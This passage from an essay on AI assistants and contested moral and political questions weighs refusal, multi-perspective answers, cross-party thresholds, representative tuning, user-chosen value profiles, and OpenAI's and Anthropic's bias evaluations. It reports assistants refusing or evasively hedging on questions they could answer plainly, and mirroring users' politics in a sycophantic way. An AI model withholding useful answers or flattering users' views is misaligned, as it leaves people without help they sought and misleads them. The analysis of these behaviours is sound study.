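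| Giving verdicts only where the parties agree | "Don't deceive your parents about your plans. Whether you owe them the ceremony is a question that divides people within both parties." |
| Matching a representative population | "No, you don't owe them this", or the opposite, depending on whose answers the developer collected |
| Letting users choose a value profile | "No" under a profile that puts independence first, "probably yes" under one that puts family first |

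### Declining to give a verdict

A developer can train a model to recognise contested moral questions and refuse them, or to answer a related question instead, such as how other couples have combined civil and religious ceremonies. This works best when a verdict could do a lot of damage, such as when millions of people ask the same assistant how to vote. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but poor at giving users useful information or control.

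A bride who asks an assistant for advice and gets none is left alone with whichever relative argues hardest. OpenAI made a similar point about public issues in its 2025 rules, where it called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "a form of agenda" because refusing endorses the status quo.

An assistant can also imply a judgment when it avoids giving one. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as approval of the figure. Similarly, the bride might feel pushed toward a religious ceremony if the assistant mentioned only that most couples in her community have one.

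Even a polite refusal can take sides. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", and the rejected reply tells the user to leave him. The approved reply seems sensible for a break-up, but telling the bride that only she can decide rejects her parents' main claim, that a wedding is partly the family's decision. This may be one way that assistants come to give the individualist advice Jeripity Venkata measured. An assistant could instead say that it can't tell her how much weight her parents' wishes deserve, which leaves more of the dispute open.

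### Presenting several sides

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect diverse values. Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every reasonable answer to a question, or a single response that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable.

Ordinary tuning may already encourage models to present several perspectives to some extent, because long answers tend to include a few, according to work cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present different perspectives itself, whereas an earlier system consulted several models, each representing a community, and used another model to merge their answers.

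The approach suits questions on which thoughtful people disagree. The bride would learn her parents' best reasons, which could help her talk to them whatever she decides. It is hard to tell whether an answer has treated each side fairly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside others. The best answer has "maximum equal approval", meaning approval is equal on both sides and as high as possible.

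Suppose a developer tests three drafts for the bride.

| Draft | Approval among people who side with the bride | Approval among people who side with her parents |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly argues for independence | 85% | 30% |
| States both cases briefly | 60% | 60% |
| States both cases in full | 65% | 75% |

A rule that requires equal approval, taken literally, would pick the brief draft even though both sides prefer the full one. Ranking drafts by the lower of the two sides' approval percentages avoids this problem and seems closer to what Stray wants.

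In the wedding example, the sides are people who agree with the bride and people who agree with her parents. Stray points out that the sides depend on the issue. Democrats and Republicans could rate an answer about the wedding equally, and it could still be unfair to religious families in both parties.

Stray considered and rejected two simpler standards. A developer could train a model never to change anyone's opinion, but the model would then have to hide good arguments. A developer could also require it to state only facts, but a selection of true facts can mislead. Equal approval from both sides has limits too, because people with strong views tend to see even balanced reports as biased. Stray suggests the best possible answer on a question like the war in Gaza might satisfy only 20% of each side.

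Presenting two sides can also make a weak position look respectable. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought models should answer plainly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered plainly 64.6% of the time. Both models are old now, and GPT-4o classified the answers, with 75% agreement in a small human check. Still, a model that has learned to balance political opinions can evidently do the same with basic rights.

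The Declaration requires both spouses' free consent to a marriage. If a bride's parents had picked a husband for her and wouldn't accept a refusal, an assistant that gave their case equal space would be failing her. The developer therefore still needs a list of questions that the assistant should answer directly. OpenAI's 2025 rules warned against "false neutrality" on such questions. One example was whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to prevent a nuclear war, and the approved answer was "Yes". In his order on "woke AI", Trump complains about a model that got a similar question wrong, so the company and the White House agree on this point.

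### Giving verdicts only where the parties agree

A developer could survey members of both parties and allow a verdict only when a large majority in each party gives the same answer. If $p_D$ and $p_R$ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give an answer, the assistant endorses it when

$$\min(p_D,\, p_R) \geq t$$

where $t$ is a threshold such as 75%. The assistant would condemn embezzlement, which hardly anyone in either party approves of, and would give no verdict on abortion.

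The threshold needs to be well above half. Suppose again that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans side with the bride. If the assistant only compared majorities, it would treat her wedding as a partisan issue and give no verdict, although the parties hardly differ. With a threshold of 75%, it would still give no verdict, but for the better reason that people in both parties are divided.

This option comes closest to meeting the objection about partisanship, since the majority in each party would agree with every verdict. It might also still allow verdicts on many dilemmas. In Russo and colleagues' collection of Reddit dilemmas, commenters were split more evenly than 60–40 on only about a fifth of the cases. If members of both parties judged the cases as the commenters did, a 60% threshold would allow verdicts on most of the rest, but nobody has checked whether they do.

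The main weakness of following the moral views both parties share is that both parties can be wrong. In the 1950s, most Americans in both parties disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. An assistant that did this would have told an interracial couple not to marry. It would have changed its advice only after most people had changed their minds, and if people relied on it for moral guidance, it could have slowed that change.

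The rule also gives each party a veto over the assistant's verdicts. If one party's leaders turned their voters against childhood vaccines, the assistant would have to stop telling parents that they ought to vaccinate, even though the medical evidence had not changed. A developer could make exceptions for such cases, but would then be deciding which verdicts were too important to leave to the parties.

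### Matching a representative population

A developer can collect judgments from a representative sample and tune the model to match them, instead of comparing parties. This corrects for a group of raters that has two Democrats for every Republican. Pooling judgments can also stop assistants from drifting towards their own users' politics, as it largely did in the experiment with small models.

The developer must then decide what matching means. Suppose 60% of the population sides with the bride. A model that always gives the majority's answer would side with every bride in her position and never express the view of the other 40%. Sorensen and colleagues describe an alternative called distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each answer as often as the population does. This preserves the variety of opinion across thousands of conversations, but it makes the advice each person gets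 random. Out of ten brides in the same situation, the model would tell about four that they owed their parents the ceremony and the rest that they didn't.

An assistant might make better use of the same data by telling the bride that about 60% of people would side with her and explaining why the others wouldn't. This would inform her but leave her without a recommendation.

Someone also has to choose which population the assistant should match. Suppose 60% of Americans would side with the bride, but only 30% of people in the country her parents came from would. An assistant that matches the American majority would support her. If the developer gave both countries equal weight, support would fall to 45% and the same method would favour her parents. OpenAI introduced its worldwide survey by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but the company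 still had to choose whom to ask.

A representative sample does not make an assistant neutral on contested issues either. Suppose 55% of a country's partisans belong to one party, and 80% of each party's members give their party's answer. The larger party's answer then leads by 53% to 47% in the sample. Under the formula for preference feedback, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a fully trained assistant would give that answer 77% of the time. A developer could prevent this by giving the parties equal weight, but the sample would no longer represent the population.

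### Letting users choose a value profile

Sorensen and colleagues use the term "steerable pluralism" for a model's ability to faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. An assistant could let users choose among profiles, such as one that puts family obligations first and another that puts independence first. Fisher and colleagues note that a developer could do this by storing different instructions for each user or by training a small part of the model for each profile.

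Companies already let users and developers choose an assistant's political viewpoint to some extent. The settings described in OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* change the tone of ChatGPT's answers but not the facts in them, and users can also ask for a particular point of view. Businesses that build on these models have more freedom. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI admitted that the person using the product might not know about the instruction.

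Stating the choice openly is more honest. A bride who knows that her assistant puts independence first can discount its advice or compare it with another profile's. Outsiders can also check whether the assistant behaves as described. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's economic and social leanings separately, along with likely sources of bias such as its training data. These labels would have to be based on audits rather than marketing, since Arya's marketing was a poor guide to its answers.

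Knowing about a lean doesn't reliably protect people from it, as the city budget experiment suggested, though a blunt warning beforehand may help.

The profiles' names also matter. If they are called "liberal" and "conservative", a bride has to pick a political side to get advice about her wedding. Names that describe values would avoid this. Many Democrats, for example, would choose a profile called "family first". People who never choose a profile would get the default, so the developer would still be choosing for them.

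A menu could also produce the split that critics fear, but within a single product, if the bride chose independence and her parents chose family. Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful about variety, and suggest that a market of assistants with different, known biases could be neutral as a whole, much as a varied press can be. But only people who consult more than one assistant would get balanced advice. A menu makes comparison easier, because the bride could read the "family first" answer without opening another app.

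### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as fair

OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it revised the Model Spec in October 2026 because models need to understand human values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The political rules seem to have changed less than the document's structure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

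In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should present what supporters and critics say, just as it would for anyone else. Fisher and colleagues call treating all users alike "uniform neutrality". They contrast it with "reflective neutrality", in which an assistant mirrors each user's politics, which is hard to distinguish from sycophancy in practice. Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI's rule but worries about the implications of the company having to spell it out.

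OpenAI had published its own test a year earlier, in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording each topic five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Some concerned family life, including whether young mothers are happy. GPT-5 then scored models' answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

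- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI defines a fair answer as one that discusses the issue, covers the legitimate views and stays equally objective however the user words the question. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Charged liberal questions caused the most bias. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias.

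That figure understates how often political answers are biased, because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 3.9% of answers were political, matching the share of political conversations in Zu's collection, up to about 1 in 400 political answers could be biased. That rate is still far below the Post's result for the later GPT-5.5. Some of the difference is because the Post asked only about disputed issues and allowed 30 words. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, the questions and the model answers, and used its own model as the judge, so its estimate needs an outside check.

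Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines fairness as giving equal help to opposing political sides. The researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair contained one request from each side. For example, one request might be for an essay defending Democratic health care policy and the other for an essay defending Republican health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

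| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter. Claude may have had an advantage because it ran with its usual system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Using a Claude model as the judge probably mattered less, since GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgments 92% of the time. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, and even the best, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in only 46% of its responses. The standard doesn't apply to every product built on Claude, because Anthropic lets business customers configure the model to reflect their own values.

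A model can pass Anthropic's test and still take sides when asked for its opinion. Grok 4 helped both sides almost equally in Anthropic's test, but a later version usually took one side in the Post's test. The models differ, but helping both sides equally is also a different skill from staying neutral when asked for an opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give quite different results. The choice of measure matters in practice because US agencies may now ask companies for the results of such tests.

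Both methods would work for family advice. A researcher could have the bride ask for help with a letter declining the ceremony and her mother ask for help with a letter pleading for it. An assistant that wrote two equally thoughtful letters would be even-handed by Anthropic's standard. But it could still tell every bride who asked for a verdict that she owed her parents nothing, so the researcher would also need to ask for a verdict.
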